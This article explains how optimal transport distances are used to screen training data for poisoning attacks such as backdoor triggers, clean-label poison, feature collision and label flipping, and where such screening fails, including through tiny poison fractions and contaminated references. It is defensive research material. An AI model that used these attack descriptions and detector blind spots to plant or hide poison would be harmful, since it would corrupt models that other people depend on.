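# Detecting poisoned training data with optimal transport distances, and where the method fails

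## How poisoning changes a dataset and how optimal transport measures the change

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the machine-learning model makes errors the attacker chooses, or just works badly. Optimal transport finds the way to rearrange one distribution of mass into another with the least total movement, counting both how much mass moves and how far. A dataset can be treated as a distribution with equal mass on every example. Someone with a small sample they trust to be clean, called the reference set, can then compute how far the training data are from it. An unusually large distance is a reason to suspect tampering, and the examples that contribute most to it are the first to inspect.

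The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Training sets have since grown too large for anyone to read, and much of their material comes from the open web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites an earlier finding that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the dataset still pointed to.

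### Attackers and their poisons

The attacker controls only part of the training data, and the training procedure is ordinary. The defender has the training data and a few clean examples from a separate source, which the attacker cannot tamper with. A poisoned sample is any training example that the attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model does. The poison fraction, γ, is the share of poisoned samples in the training set.

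Many attackers aim for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of how well this works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target class. A successful backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged and pushes the attack success rate towards 100%. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore miss it, which is one reason defenders examine the training data.

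In a dirty-label backdoor, a poisoned sample's label does not match its content. BadNets, the 2017 attack that opened this line of research, stamped a patch on some training images and relabelled them as the target class. A person checking the images would find, for example, a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign.

A clean-label backdoor passes that check because the attacker changes only the input, and the image still matches its label. Such attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to NIST, but the attacker needs less control over the data. In malware detection, for instance, attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software then labels them.

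Feature collision also keeps the labels correct, but it uses no trigger. The attacker chooses a particular test input in advance and tries to make the model misclassify it. The poisoned samples look ordinary, but their representations (the lists of numbers the network computes from an input before classifying it) lie close to the target's representation. Abbasi and colleagues group feature collision with clean-label backdoors, while NIST treats it as targeted poisoning. NIST's grouping is more useful to someone screening data because feature collision has no repeated trigger to look for.

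In label flipping, the crudest of the four, the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the simplest dirty-label poison, with no trigger and the aim of reducing accuracy in general. NIST points out that ruining a model this way may require flipping a large share of the labels. Flipping and backdoor attacks can overlap, since *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists a method, FLIP, that plants a backdoor through label changes alone.

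Data screening assumes that poisoned samples differ from regular ones. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes them more exactly as a special kind of outlier, because they have to produce a specific behaviour in the model. The poison must therefore contain something the model can learn, but this may have little effect on the distance the defender computes.

### The poisoned dataset as a mixture

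Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, write the situation as a mixture of two distributions. Let P be the distribution of clean examples, each an input together with its label, and let Q be the distribution of poisoned ones. If the attacker replaces each training example with probability γ, the training data follow

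(1 − γ)P + γQ.

The defender has N examples from this mixture and M further examples from P. The mixture differs from P by γ(Q − P), and any detector has to rely on that difference. It can be small because γ is small or because Q is close to P. If Q equals P, there is nothing to detect, so Pichler and colleagues, who prove limits on detection from this starting point, must assume that Q differs from P.

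Types of poisoning differ in where Q departs from P. A dirty-label backdoor changes both the inputs and how they relate to the labels. A clean-label backdoor changes the inputs within a class. Feature collision may change the pixels very little but the network's representation of them substantially. Flipping labels in place leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so a distance computed on inputs alone cannot detect it.

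The formula is an idealisation because it treats poisoning as random replacement. If an attacker alters only pictures of dogs, the data contains fewer clean pictures of dogs, and the unaltered examples are no longer a fair sample of P.

### The transport problem

Take n training points x₁, …, xₙ with masses a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 1, and m reference points y₁, …, yₘ with masses b₁, …, bₘ that also add up to 1. The ground cost cᵢⱼ is the price of moving one unit of mass from xᵢ to yⱼ. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers πᵢⱼ, where πᵢⱼ is the mass that travels from xᵢ to yⱼ. Row i has to add up to aᵢ, because all the mass at xᵢ must leave, and column j has to add up to bⱼ, because yⱼ must receive exactly its share. Leonid Kantorovich's problem, from 1942, is to find the cheapest such plan:

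minimise Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼπᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = aᵢ, Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = bⱼ and πᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, which exact solvers can handle. A plan may split the mass of one point among several destinations, and it usually must, because training sets are nearly always larger than reference sets. When both sets are the same size and all points have equal mass, at least one optimal plan pairs the points one to one. Gabriel Peyré and Marco Cuturi prove this in *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), the standard textbook on numerical methods for optimal transport.

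If the ground cost is distance, the minimum is the Wasserstein distance W1, also known as the earth mover's distance. If the cost is squared distance, the square root of the minimum is W2. Wasserstein distances can be used to defend against poison during training as well as to screen for it. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance in an optimisation that prepares the model for distributions near the observed one.

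### Prices, and the formula for W1

Every linear programme has a second form, its dual, and the textbook explains this one with a commercial story. A haulier offers to take over the whole job, charging fᵢ to collect a unit at xᵢ and gⱼ to deliver a unit at yⱼ. The customer refuses if any route comes out dearer than moving the goods directly, so the haulier has to keep fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ cᵢⱼ for every pair. Within that limit the haulier wants the largest income:

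maximise Σᵢ fᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼbⱼ, subject to fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ cᵢⱼ.

The largest income equals the lowest transport cost. The optimal prices are the dual potentials, and an optimal plan moves mass only along routes where fᵢ + gⱼ equals cᵢⱼ. Raising every collection price by 5 and lowering every delivery price by 5 leaves the total charge unchanged, so only differences between potentials matter. Mass at a training point with a high potential relative to the others adds more to the transport cost, so some detectors compute suspicion scores from the potentials.

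For W1 the two price lists reduce to one function. When the ground cost is a distance d, as Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, explains, one can set g = −f and let f be any function that never changes faster than the distance itself: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y). Such a function is 1-Lipschitz. The result is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula. For a training distribution α and a reference distribution β,

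W1(α, β) = the maximum, over all 1-Lipschitz f, of (average of f over α) − (average of f over β).

W1 is the largest gap that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between its averages on the two datasets. *Mendata* (2023), a method for purifying manipulated training data, approximates this distance by training a neural network under the 1-Lipschitz constraint.

The formula also gives the effect of poisoning on W1 in one line. The training distribution differs from P by γ(Q − P), and the factor γ comes straight out of the averages:

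W1((1 − γ)P + γQ, P) = γ · W1(P, Q).

The signal is the poison fraction γ times the distance between the clean data and the poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker picks images at random and adds a trigger that moves each of them by at most s, and the ground cost ignores labels. Then the dataset moves by at most γs. If 1% of the images are poisoned and each moves by at most 0.5, the dataset moves by at most 0.005.

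W2 is more sensitive than W1 to moving small amounts of mass. In an example from Peyré, moving a share t of the mass from 0 to 1 gives a W1 distance of t and a W2 distance of √t, so moving 1% of the mass gives 0.01 for W1 and 0.1 for W2. The larger value does not by itself make W2 the better detector, because W2 is never smaller than W1, even between two clean samples.

### Four points by hand

Let the reference set be 0, 1, 2, 3 and the training set 0, 1, 2, 10, with mass 1/4 on every point. W1 uses ordinary distance. On a line, pairing the points in sorted order is optimal. Three training points equal their partners and add nothing to the total. The fourth moves from 10 to 3, a distance of 7, with mass 1/4, so W1 = 7/4, all of it from that point. W2 squares the distance before weighting it and then takes the square root, which gives √(49/4) = 3.5.

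The cumulative shares give the same answer. Below 3, the two datasets have equal cumulative shares. From 3 to 10, the reference set's share is 1 and the training set's is 3/4, so the gap is 1/4 over a length of 7, which gives 1/4 × 7 = 7/4.

The dual problem can confirm that a transport plan is optimal. The function f(x) = x is 1-Lipschitz, and its average is 13/4 over the training points and 6/4 over the reference points, a difference of 7/4. For any 1-Lipschitz function, this difference is at most the transport cost of any plan. A plan with a transport cost of 7/4 is therefore optimal, and so is f.

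The function that stays at 0 up to x = 3 and then rises as x − 3 also reaches 7/4. It gives the training points the potentials 0, 0, 0 and 7, while f(x) = x gives them 0, 1, 2 and 10. The potentials of the three unpoisoned points are therefore not unique, even after the additive constant is fixed. Every optimal solution still gives the point at 10 the highest potential of the four. But the distance would be the same if that point were a rare, genuine measurement instead of a poisoned one.

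### Making the calculation affordable

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the time needed for an exact solution grows cubically with the size of the data, which is too fast for large datasets. The usual remedy is entropic regularisation, which adds to the transport cost a term ε · Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ log(πᵢⱼ / aᵢbⱼ) that penalises plans for concentrating on a few routes. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this smoothed problem by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until their sums match the weights of the two datasets. *LAVA* reports that its running time is nearly linear. However, smoothing blurs the plan. When the two-point dataset {0, 1} is compared with itself, the exact distance is 0, but with ε = 1 the optimal smoothed plan sends about 27% of the mass to the wrong point, at a transport cost of 0.27. With ε = 0.1 that cost falls below 0.0001. As ε shrinks, the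 smoothed potentials approach the exact ones if the exact ones are unique, which they are not in the four-point example.

The sliced distance is another shortcut. It projects every training and reference point onto a random direction, computes the one-dimensional distance between the two sets of projections, and averages the results over many directions. Each one-dimensional distance requires little more than sorting, and the method needs no large table of pairwise distances, so memory is rarely a problem. Sliced distances should be compared only with other sliced distances, not with ordinary Wasserstein distances, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any particular shift. If every point of a dataset in 512 dimensions moves by 1 in the same direction, the sliced W1 is only about 0.035. Projection also shrinks the random spread of the clean data,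 so a shift that produces a small sliced distance can still be detectable.

### How other distances behave without overlap

Three other measures of difference are common in machine learning. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are, to compare similarity within each dataset with similarity between the datasets. The table shows how the measures change when the last training point of the four-point example is moved to different places. The MMD column uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1, which gives a score near zero to points more than a few units apart.

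| Last training point | W1 | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 0.025 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.35 |
| 1000 | 249.25 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.35 |

Total variation jumps to 0.25 as soon as the point leaves 3 and stays at that value however far the point moves. It is a transport distance whose ground cost is 0 for staying put and 1 for any move. For two distinct single points, total variation is always 1, while the Wasserstein distance equals the distance between them, as Peyré notes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite once the training data contain anything the reference set lacks. Both measures are therefore useless on raw samples of photographs. No two photographs are identical, so even two clean samples have total variation 1 and infinite divergence.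 A defender would first have to estimate smooth densities to use either measure.

MMD is the stronger alternative. It tracks the displacement while that is small relative to the kernel width, then levels off. This can be an advantage, because one clean outlier at 1000 cannot dominate the result as it does with W1. With a suitable kernel, MMD is also a true metric and computable from finite samples, two properties that are part of why Just and colleagues prefer transport. A better reason to prefer transport is that the calculation returns a plan as well as a distance. The plan records which reference points receive each training point's mass, and the transport cost.

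### Three different tasks

Defenders use these distances for three tasks, and success at one is weak evidence for another.

Pichler and colleagues treat detecting poison in a whole dataset as a hypothesis test, in which the detector receives the suspect data and the clean examples and returns a single bit indicating whether the dataset contains poison. Because the shift in W1 is proportional to γ, a very small amount of poison can leave the overall distance well inside its normal range, even when each poisoned sample is far from the clean data.

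A ranking orders the training samples from most to least suspicious, so that someone can inspect or delete those at the top. *LAVA* ranks samples using the dual potentials of a transport problem between training and validation data. A ranking can succeed where an alarm fails, because a handful of extreme points will still come first. But some samples rank highest even in clean data, so a high rank doesn't show that a sample is poisoned.

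Comparing decision patterns requires the defender to train a model on the suspect data first, whereas an alarm or a ranking does not. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022), for example, compares heatmaps that mark how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's decision. A model with a backdoor can be expected to rely on the trigger when one is present. The mass in the transport problem is now the heat on one image rather than the examples in a dataset. The method uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is related to W1 and W2 but compares the distances within one heatmap with the distances within another, so the two heatmaps need not line up.

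## Choosing the clean reference, the features and the cost

Before computing any distance, a defender has to decide which samples to trust as clean, how to represent each sample as a point, and what cost to assign to moving mass between points. A poor choice can hide poisoned samples or make clean data look poisoned, and a more exact transport solver won't fix either problem.

### Where trusted samples come from

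The safest reference comes from outside the suspect data. *Mendata* gives the example of a company whose employees produce the samples themselves. Some datasets also come with a checked portion. Clothing1M, for example, has over a million web images with unreliable labels and a separate curated set. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2024), a version of *LAVA* that processes data in batches, used the curated set as its reference.

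Checking labels is cheap. Just and colleagues quote $12 per 1,000 samples on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, or $120 for the 10,000 they use. But people checking images by eye often miss poison whose label is right. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave 48 professional labellers sets of 1,000 small images in which a tenth were poisoned, using 16 different attacks. The labellers missed about 8% of the flipped labels, and 11% of the samples in which both image and label had changed. When only the image had changed, they missed over 86%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. If 1% of a source is clean-label poison and staff check 1,000 of its images by eye, about ten of those images will be poisoned, and eight or nine of them will end up in the reference.

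Automatic selection with outlier detectors was no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues also tested five detectors, keeping the images that each scored as least suspicious. For each of four attacks, at least two of the five produced a set with more poison than a random draw would have. Their own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a split of the data such that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. It selected entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. However, both Meta-Sift and transport distances rely on the poison shifting the distribution, so poison subtle enough to escape one may well escape the other.

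A defender with few trusted samples can try to generate more. In *De-Pois*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generative network on a small trusted set and added its output to the set. They acknowledge that such output tends to lack variety, and they added a second network to counter this. Even varied synthetic samples carry little information about honest data that the original trusted set didn't cover.

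### A reference with poison in it

The effect of a contaminated reference on W1 follows from the mixture formula. Let a share η of the reference be poisoned in the same way as a share γ of the training data. The two distributions then differ by (γ − η)(Q − P), so for a fixed ground cost the distance between them is

|γ − η| · W1(P, Q).

If 5% of the training data and 1% of the reference are poisoned, a fifth of the signal is lost, and if both are 1% poisoned, all of it is lost. A reference drawn at random from the training data is therefore useless for this purpose, however large it is, because on average it contains the same fraction of poison as the training data (η = γ).

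A poisoned reference point can also make the rankings of single samples less accurate, because similar poison in the training data can be moved to it at a low transport cost. If one of 100 reference points is poisoned, it can receive 1% of the total mass, which is all the poison if γ is 1%.

Other defences can fail far more abruptly. Zeng and colleagues tested five that need clean samples and don't use optimal transport. A frequency-based detector found 99.95% of the poisoned samples when it had 100 clean images, but 3% when one of those 100 was poisoned.

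The closest evidence for a Wasserstein method comes from *Mendata*, which alters suspect images until their features resemble those of the reference set. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Of these, 500 carried a clean-label backdoor. The attack success rate was 89% without a defence. The table shows the rate after repair for two approximate reference sizes.

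| Poison in the reference | 5,000 samples | 15,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.2% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.9% | 7.5% | 31.9% |

At 0.9% contamination, the larger reference did much worse. It contained about 135 of the 500 poisoned images, compared with about 45 in the smaller one. *Mendata* keeps the reference unaltered in the final training set, so the model trained on those images as they were. The experiment therefore combines the harm from a worse repair target with the harm from training on unrepaired poison. Someone who only measures distances against the reference faces the first problem, and also the second if the reference is later added to the training data.

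### How many samples the reference needs

Just and colleagues varied the size of the reference on CIFAR-10 after giving a quarter of the training images random wrong labels. With 5,000 reference samples instead of 10,000, *LAVA* detected wrong labels nearly as well. With 2,000, 500 or 200, its detection rate fell by more than half. They also report that 2,000 samples are enough to find 80% of the wrong labels, but this required discarding 25,000 images, half of the dataset. Discarding half at random would have found 50%.

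Part of this decline may come from the encoder, the network that turns images into features, rather than from transport. *LAVA* also uses the reference to train this encoder, which classified about 65% of clean images correctly when trained on 10,000 samples and about 25% when trained on 500. A smaller reference therefore meant both a coarser picture of the clean data and worse features, and the ablation did not separate the two effects. A defender with 1,000 trusted samples and a good encoder from elsewhere might do better than these figures suggest.

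The number of reference samples per class probably matters more than the total. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, so 10,000 samples give 1,000 per class and 500 give 50. A dataset with 1,000 classes would need a million reference samples to have 1,000 per class.

Large references also need a lot of memory. Kessler and colleagues calculate that a full table of costs between 100,000 training samples and 100,000 reference samples takes at least 74 GB. They avoid the table by comparing batches, of 1,024 samples by default, but this leaves only about 100 samples per CIFAR-10 class in each comparison. In a test on noisy images, drawing batches at random worked about as well as balancing them by class, but they caution that balance could matter more when a dataset has many classes relative to the batch size.

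### Pixels or learned features

The simplest way to turn an image into a point is to list its pixel values, but distances between such points mostly reflect differences that don't matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who adds a backdoor trigger by turning nine black pixels in the corner white moves the image by √27, or about 5.2. Brightening the whole image by just 0.1 moves it further, by about 5.5.

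One of the five outlier detectors that Zeng and colleagues tried has the same weakness. It measures the pixel distance between each image and the average image of its class. When the attack flipped labels, 92% of the images it kept in the affected class were clean, compared with 83% for a random draw. It only matched a random draw against a feature-collision attack and a clean-label backdoor, and did slightly worse against BadNets. Distance to a class average is cruder than a transport distance, but a transport distance computed on pixels also misses whatever the pixels fail to capture.

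Most defenders therefore measure distances between an encoder's features, so the encoder's training data matters. For example, a poisoned picture might show a dog with a trigger in the corner and carry the label "cat". An encoder trained only on the reference, like the one in *LAVA*, has not learned to associate the trigger with cats. It will usually place the picture among the dogs, where the label "cat" is out of place. An encoder trained on the suspect data has learned the backdoor, so it may place the picture near the cats, which reduces or removes the mismatch between the features and the label.

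Clean-label backdoors complicate this advice, because the trigger is the only thing wrong with a poisoned image. An encoder trained without the trigger may produce nearly the same features whether or not it is present, whereas a model trained on the suspect data must respond to the trigger for the backdoor to work. Several detectors that don't use optimal transport therefore deliberately train a model on the suspect data. Spectral filtering, for example, looks for an unusual direction in that model's features.

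A third option is an encoder trained by someone else on a large public dataset. *Mendata* uses a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and also suggests CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. The defender then doesn't have to train an encoder on the trusted samples, so a few hundred of them may be more useful. But the defender must also trust the encoder's training data, and Zeng and colleagues have web data on that scale in mind when they warn about untrusted sources.

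The choice of encoder can also make a detector look better in tests than it would in practice. Kessler and colleagues created feature-collision poison using a pretrained ResNet18, a common image network, and their detector also used features from a pretrained ResNet18. If these were the same network, the poisoned frogs resembled a cat in the feature space where the detector measured distance, so their "frog" labels stood out. Poison made with a different network might have looked more like ordinary frogs to the detector.

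An encoder's architecture seems to matter less than the data it was trained on. Just and colleagues compared several encoders and found similar detection rates. But their comparison used unaltered images with wrong labels, so it is weak evidence of how well each encoder picks up triggers.

### A cost that includes the label

To expose flipped labels, the ground cost has to include the label, but there is no obvious distance between "cat" and "truck". Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, solved this by treating each label as the distribution of the feature vectors that carry it. Two labels are close if their samples have similar features, and the Wasserstein distance measures how similar. In the form that Just and colleagues use, the cost of moving mass from a training sample (x, y) to a reference sample (x′, y′) is

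d(x, x′) + c · W(class y, class y′).

The first term is the distance between the two samples' features. The second compares all training samples labelled y with all reference samples labelled y′, and the weight c sets how much the label counts. Computing W also means solving a transport problem, so one transport problem is nested inside another. Both terms are in the same units, so doubling every feature value doubles both and keeps their ratio the same.

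An invented example shows what this cost can and cannot separate. The feature distance is 1 between samples with the same content and 6 between samples of different classes. The label cost is 0.5 within a class, since two cat samples are never identical, and 5 between classes. The weight c is 1.

| Training sample | Destination | Feature distance | Label cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | cat | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
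| Dog labelled "cat" | cat | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Dog labelled "cat" | dog | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Cat with a faint trigger | cat | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The mislabelled dog looks different from the reference cats and has a different label from the reference dogs, so even its lowest transport cost is 6, four times that of a clean sample. The clean-label poison has a transport cost of 1.7, and many clean cats with an odd pose or background will have a higher one.

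The label term can't help with the clean-label sample, because every training sample labelled "cat" has the same label cost to reach a given class. Poison does raise that cost. If a tenth of the training samples labelled "cat" are really dogs, the label cost from "cat" to "cat" might rise from 0.5 to about 1. But the increase also applies to the clean samples labelled "cat", so it makes the whole dataset look more distant without separating the poisoned samples from the others.

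The figures 6 and 5 also depend on the classes involved. In tests by Just and colleagues, *LAVA*'s detection rate in the first 500 images inspected was 94% for deer hidden among trucks, but about 46% for cats hidden among dogs. When a dirty-label attacker moves images between similar classes, the appearance and label distances are both smaller.

Just and colleagues varied the weights of the two terms on the same wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images and found that equal weights worked best. Detection got steadily worse as they raised the feature weight from 1 to 5, 10 and 100, and at 100 it was about as good as chance. With a weight that large, ordinary variation between dogs can outweigh a wrong label. In the example, a feature weight of 100 gives a clean dog a cost of 100.5 and the mislabelled dog a cost of 105, but a clean dog at feature distance 1.05 has a cost of 105.5.

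Raising the label weight to 10, 50 and 100 also hurt detection, which is harder to explain because the errors were in the labels. Just and colleagues attribute it to the features no longer counting for enough. Differences between classes may also contribute. If the same-class label cost is 0.5 for cats and 0.6 for trucks, a weight of 100 makes the cost of every clean truck 10 higher than that of a clean cat. The cost of a dog labelled "cat" is only 5 higher than a clean cat's when the dog is transported to the cats.

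Equal weights are a reasonable default, but the ablation supporting them covered only flipped labels. Clean-label poison shows up only in the feature term, so a larger feature weight might work better there.

The label term is also expensive to compute. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi show that solving all the inner problems exactly can take time proportional to n⁵ log n for n samples. Their shortcut replaces each class with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance, because W2 between two Gaussians has a closed formula:

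W2² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½),

where μ and μ′ are the two means, Σ and Σ′ the two covariances, and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The result never exceeds the true distance. It can fall well short of it, since, as *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) points out, the approximation captures only the first two moments. Take a class in one dimension with half its samples at −1 and half at 1, and compare it with a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1. The shortcut gives a distance of 0, while the true W2 is about 0.64. A cluster of poison inside a class is the sort of structure that a mean and a covariance can blur. Kessler and colleagues compute the class distances exactly and store them for reuse across batches, which brought their running time close to that of *LAVA*.

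### Honest data that differ from the reference

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi designed their distance to predict how well a model trained on one dataset would transfer to another. It is therefore meant to respond to benign differences between datasets, which cause false alarms when the distance is used to detect poisoning.

Class proportions are the most common case. In one experiment, Just and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 frog images and 2,500 images of each other class. *LAVA* gave many of the surplus frog images poor scores, and removing them improved the model's accuracy. The scores were useful for balancing the dataset, but these images were genuine, not poisoned.

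Frogs made up 18.2% of that training set. If they make up 10% of the reference, 8.2% of the mass has to move from frogs to other classes. In the example, this raises the transport cost per unit of that mass from 1.5 to 11, which adds 0.78 to the distance between the datasets. Mislabelling 1% of the images adds only 0.045, so the harmless surplus of frogs increases the distance about 17 times as much as the attack does.

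A defender can remove this effect by reweighting the reference so that its class proportions match those of the training data. The distance then no longer detects the change in proportions when an attacker adds extra samples to one class, so the defender should check class counts separately. The total number of samples needs no correction, because optimal transport compares proportions rather than counts. When Just and colleagues repeated a whole training set five times, its distance to the reference stayed the same.

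Reweighting doesn't help when a class has too few samples to describe it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, studied this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by keeping one class large and shrinking the other nine. They put triggers on images from the small classes and relabelled those images as the large class. When the large class was twice the size of the others, ASSET, the detector from Pan and colleagues, found 88% of the poison. It found 33% when the large class was 100 times the size, and none at 200 times. The share found by activation clustering, which groups samples by a network's internal responses, fell from 62% to 0.1% over the same range. The same number of poisoned samples also produced a stronger backdoor as the imbalance grew.

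Lin and colleagues blame detectors' reliance on class-level statistics. Large classes dominate these statistics, and small classes make them noisy. The paper didn't test a transport detector, but the class-wise cost is also a class-level statistic. If one of ten classes is 100 times the size of each of the others, a representative reference of 1,000 images contains about nine from each small class, which is too few to estimate the class's distribution well.

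The RPP detector avoids class statistics. It trains a model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image and records how much the model's predicted probabilities change. Poisoned images tend to change less, because a trigger still works under noise. RPP needs only about 100 clean samples because it uses them just to set a threshold. On CIFAR-10, it found 87% to 97% of the poison across ten attacks when the large class was twice the size of the others, and 52% to 100% when it was 100 times the size. Imbalance therefore weakened RPP too, but less than it weakened most of the other detectors.

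Even a well-chosen reference can differ from the training data, as RPP's false alarms show. In theory, with 100 clean samples and the settings Lin and colleagues chose, the detector should flag at most about 6% of clean images, but in their experiments it flagged up to 25%. The theory assumes that clean training images and clean reference images score alike. One likely reason they didn't is that the model had been trained on the training images but not on the reference images.

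New data sources cause a similar problem. Suppose a tenth of the training images come from a new type of camera, and their feature distance to the nearest suitable reference image is 1.5 instead of 1. Each then has a transport cost of 2 in the example, compared with 1.7 for the clean-label poison, so these clean images all rank as more suspicious than the poison. A defender who knows where each sample came from can collect a small trusted set for every source and compare each sample with the set from its own source.

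## Testing a whole dataset for a shift

Once a defender has a reference, features and a ground cost, they can measure the whole dataset's distance from the reference. This distance means little on its own, because even two clean samples are always some distance apart, and the usual distance between them depends on the sample sizes, the number of features and the spread of the data. The defender has to find out how large the distance would be if the dataset were clean.

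### The permutation test

The usual solution is to shuffle the samples. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, set out the procedure for the sliced distance, and it works the same way for any other:

1. Compute the distance between the n training samples and the m reference samples.
2. Pool all the samples and deal them at random into a group of n and a group of m.
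3. Compute the distance between these two groups, and repeat with fresh shuffles until there are B shuffled distances.
4. Add the original distance to the list, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the list's 1 − α quantile.

Here α is the false-alarm rate the defender will accept, often 5%. If both sets come from the same distribution, the original split is itself a random split, so its distance is among the largest 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size, dimension or distance measure. Tran and Schreuder tested this on 2,000 pairs of clean samples, with 50 points each in 60 dimensions, and found false-alarm rates between 4.8% and 5.0%.

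The guarantee holds only if both groups are treated the same way. Training the encoder on the reference data breaks this condition, because the encoder is then fitted to one group's images and not the other's. The defender also has to recompute the label term in Just and colleagues' class-wise cost after every shuffle, because that term compares training classes with reference classes.

The test unexpectedly raises no alarm in the four-point example, where the reference was 0, 1, 2, 3, the training set was 0, 1, 2, 10, and W1 was 7/4. There are 70 ways to split these eight values into two groups of four. In every split, one of the groups contains the 10, and the gap between 3 and 10 alone adds 7/4 to the distance. No split therefore gives a smaller distance than the original.

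A similar argument limits tests on large datasets. Suppose the training set contains k poisoned samples and the reference contains none. A shuffle puts all k into the training group with probability of about (n/(n + m))ᵏ. Among those shuffles, the alarm rate equals the chance of an alarm on the real data. Over all shuffles, the alarm rate is at most α. The chance of catching the poison is therefore at most about

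α / (n/(n + m))ᵏ.

If 50 of 50,000 training samples are poisoned and there are 1,000 reference samples, all 50 end up in the training group in 37% of shuffles, so the chance of an alarm is at most 0.05/0.37, or 13%. This limit holds for any distance, even if the poison looks nothing like clean data. With 10,000 reference samples, the formula gives a value far above 1, so it no longer limits the test.

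### How much poison moves the distance

For W1, the shift in the underlying distribution is γ · W1(P, Q), as derived earlier. One plan that achieves this leaves the clean share 1 − γ where it is and moves only the poisoned share γ. Under squared costs the same plan has a total cost of γ · W2(P, Q)², and taking the square root gives

W2((1 − γ)P + γQ, P) ≤ √γ · W2(P, Q).

W2 can be much less sensitive to poison than the factor √γ suggests, because that factor gives only an upper bound. Squaring the distances penalises one long move more than many short moves that cover the same total distance. Suppose the clean data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, γ is 1% and all the poison sits at 1. The bound is then 0.058, but the best plan shifts nearly every point a little, and the true distance is 0.0058, which is γ · W2(P, Q) rather than √γ · W2(P, Q). W2 responds much more strongly when an empty gap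 separates the poison from the clean data, but a subtle trigger is unlikely to create one.

A backdoor can also succeed when the distance is not large. Under smoothness assumptions, Just and colleagues prove that a model's loss on the reference data exceeds its loss on the training data by at most a multiple of the class-wise distance, plus an error term. They use the distance to predict how well a model performs on clean data. But a model with a good backdoor performs well on clean data, so their result gives no reason to expect a large distance for a backdoored dataset.

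### Sampling error in high dimension

The distance between clean samples falls very slowly as the samples grow. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) proves that in d ≥ 3 dimensions the expected W1 between a sample of size n and its own distribution is at most a constant times n^(−1/d), provided extreme values are rare enough. For data spread evenly over a cube, no better rate is possible. If the cube is divided into n equal smaller cubes, with sides proportional to n^(−1/d), a random sample of n points leaves a sizeable share of them empty, and the mass that belongs there has to come from points outside. The distance between two clean samples of size n shrinks at the same rate.

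| Dimension d | n^(−1/d) for n = 10,000 | Increase in n needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 16 times |
| 20 | 0.63 | about a million times |
| 512 | 0.98 | about 10¹⁵⁴ times |

By comparison, moving 5% of the data by one unit shifts the underlying distribution by at most 0.05. The table leaves out the constants, so it shows how the error scales rather than actual distances.

Convergence on real features is usually faster than in the last row. In *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Weed and Bach (2017) show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. If 512 features vary along only 20 directions, the row for 20 applies. They also show that data in a few tight clusters initially converge at the much faster rate n^(−1/2). An encoder that separates classes well produces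 similar clusters.

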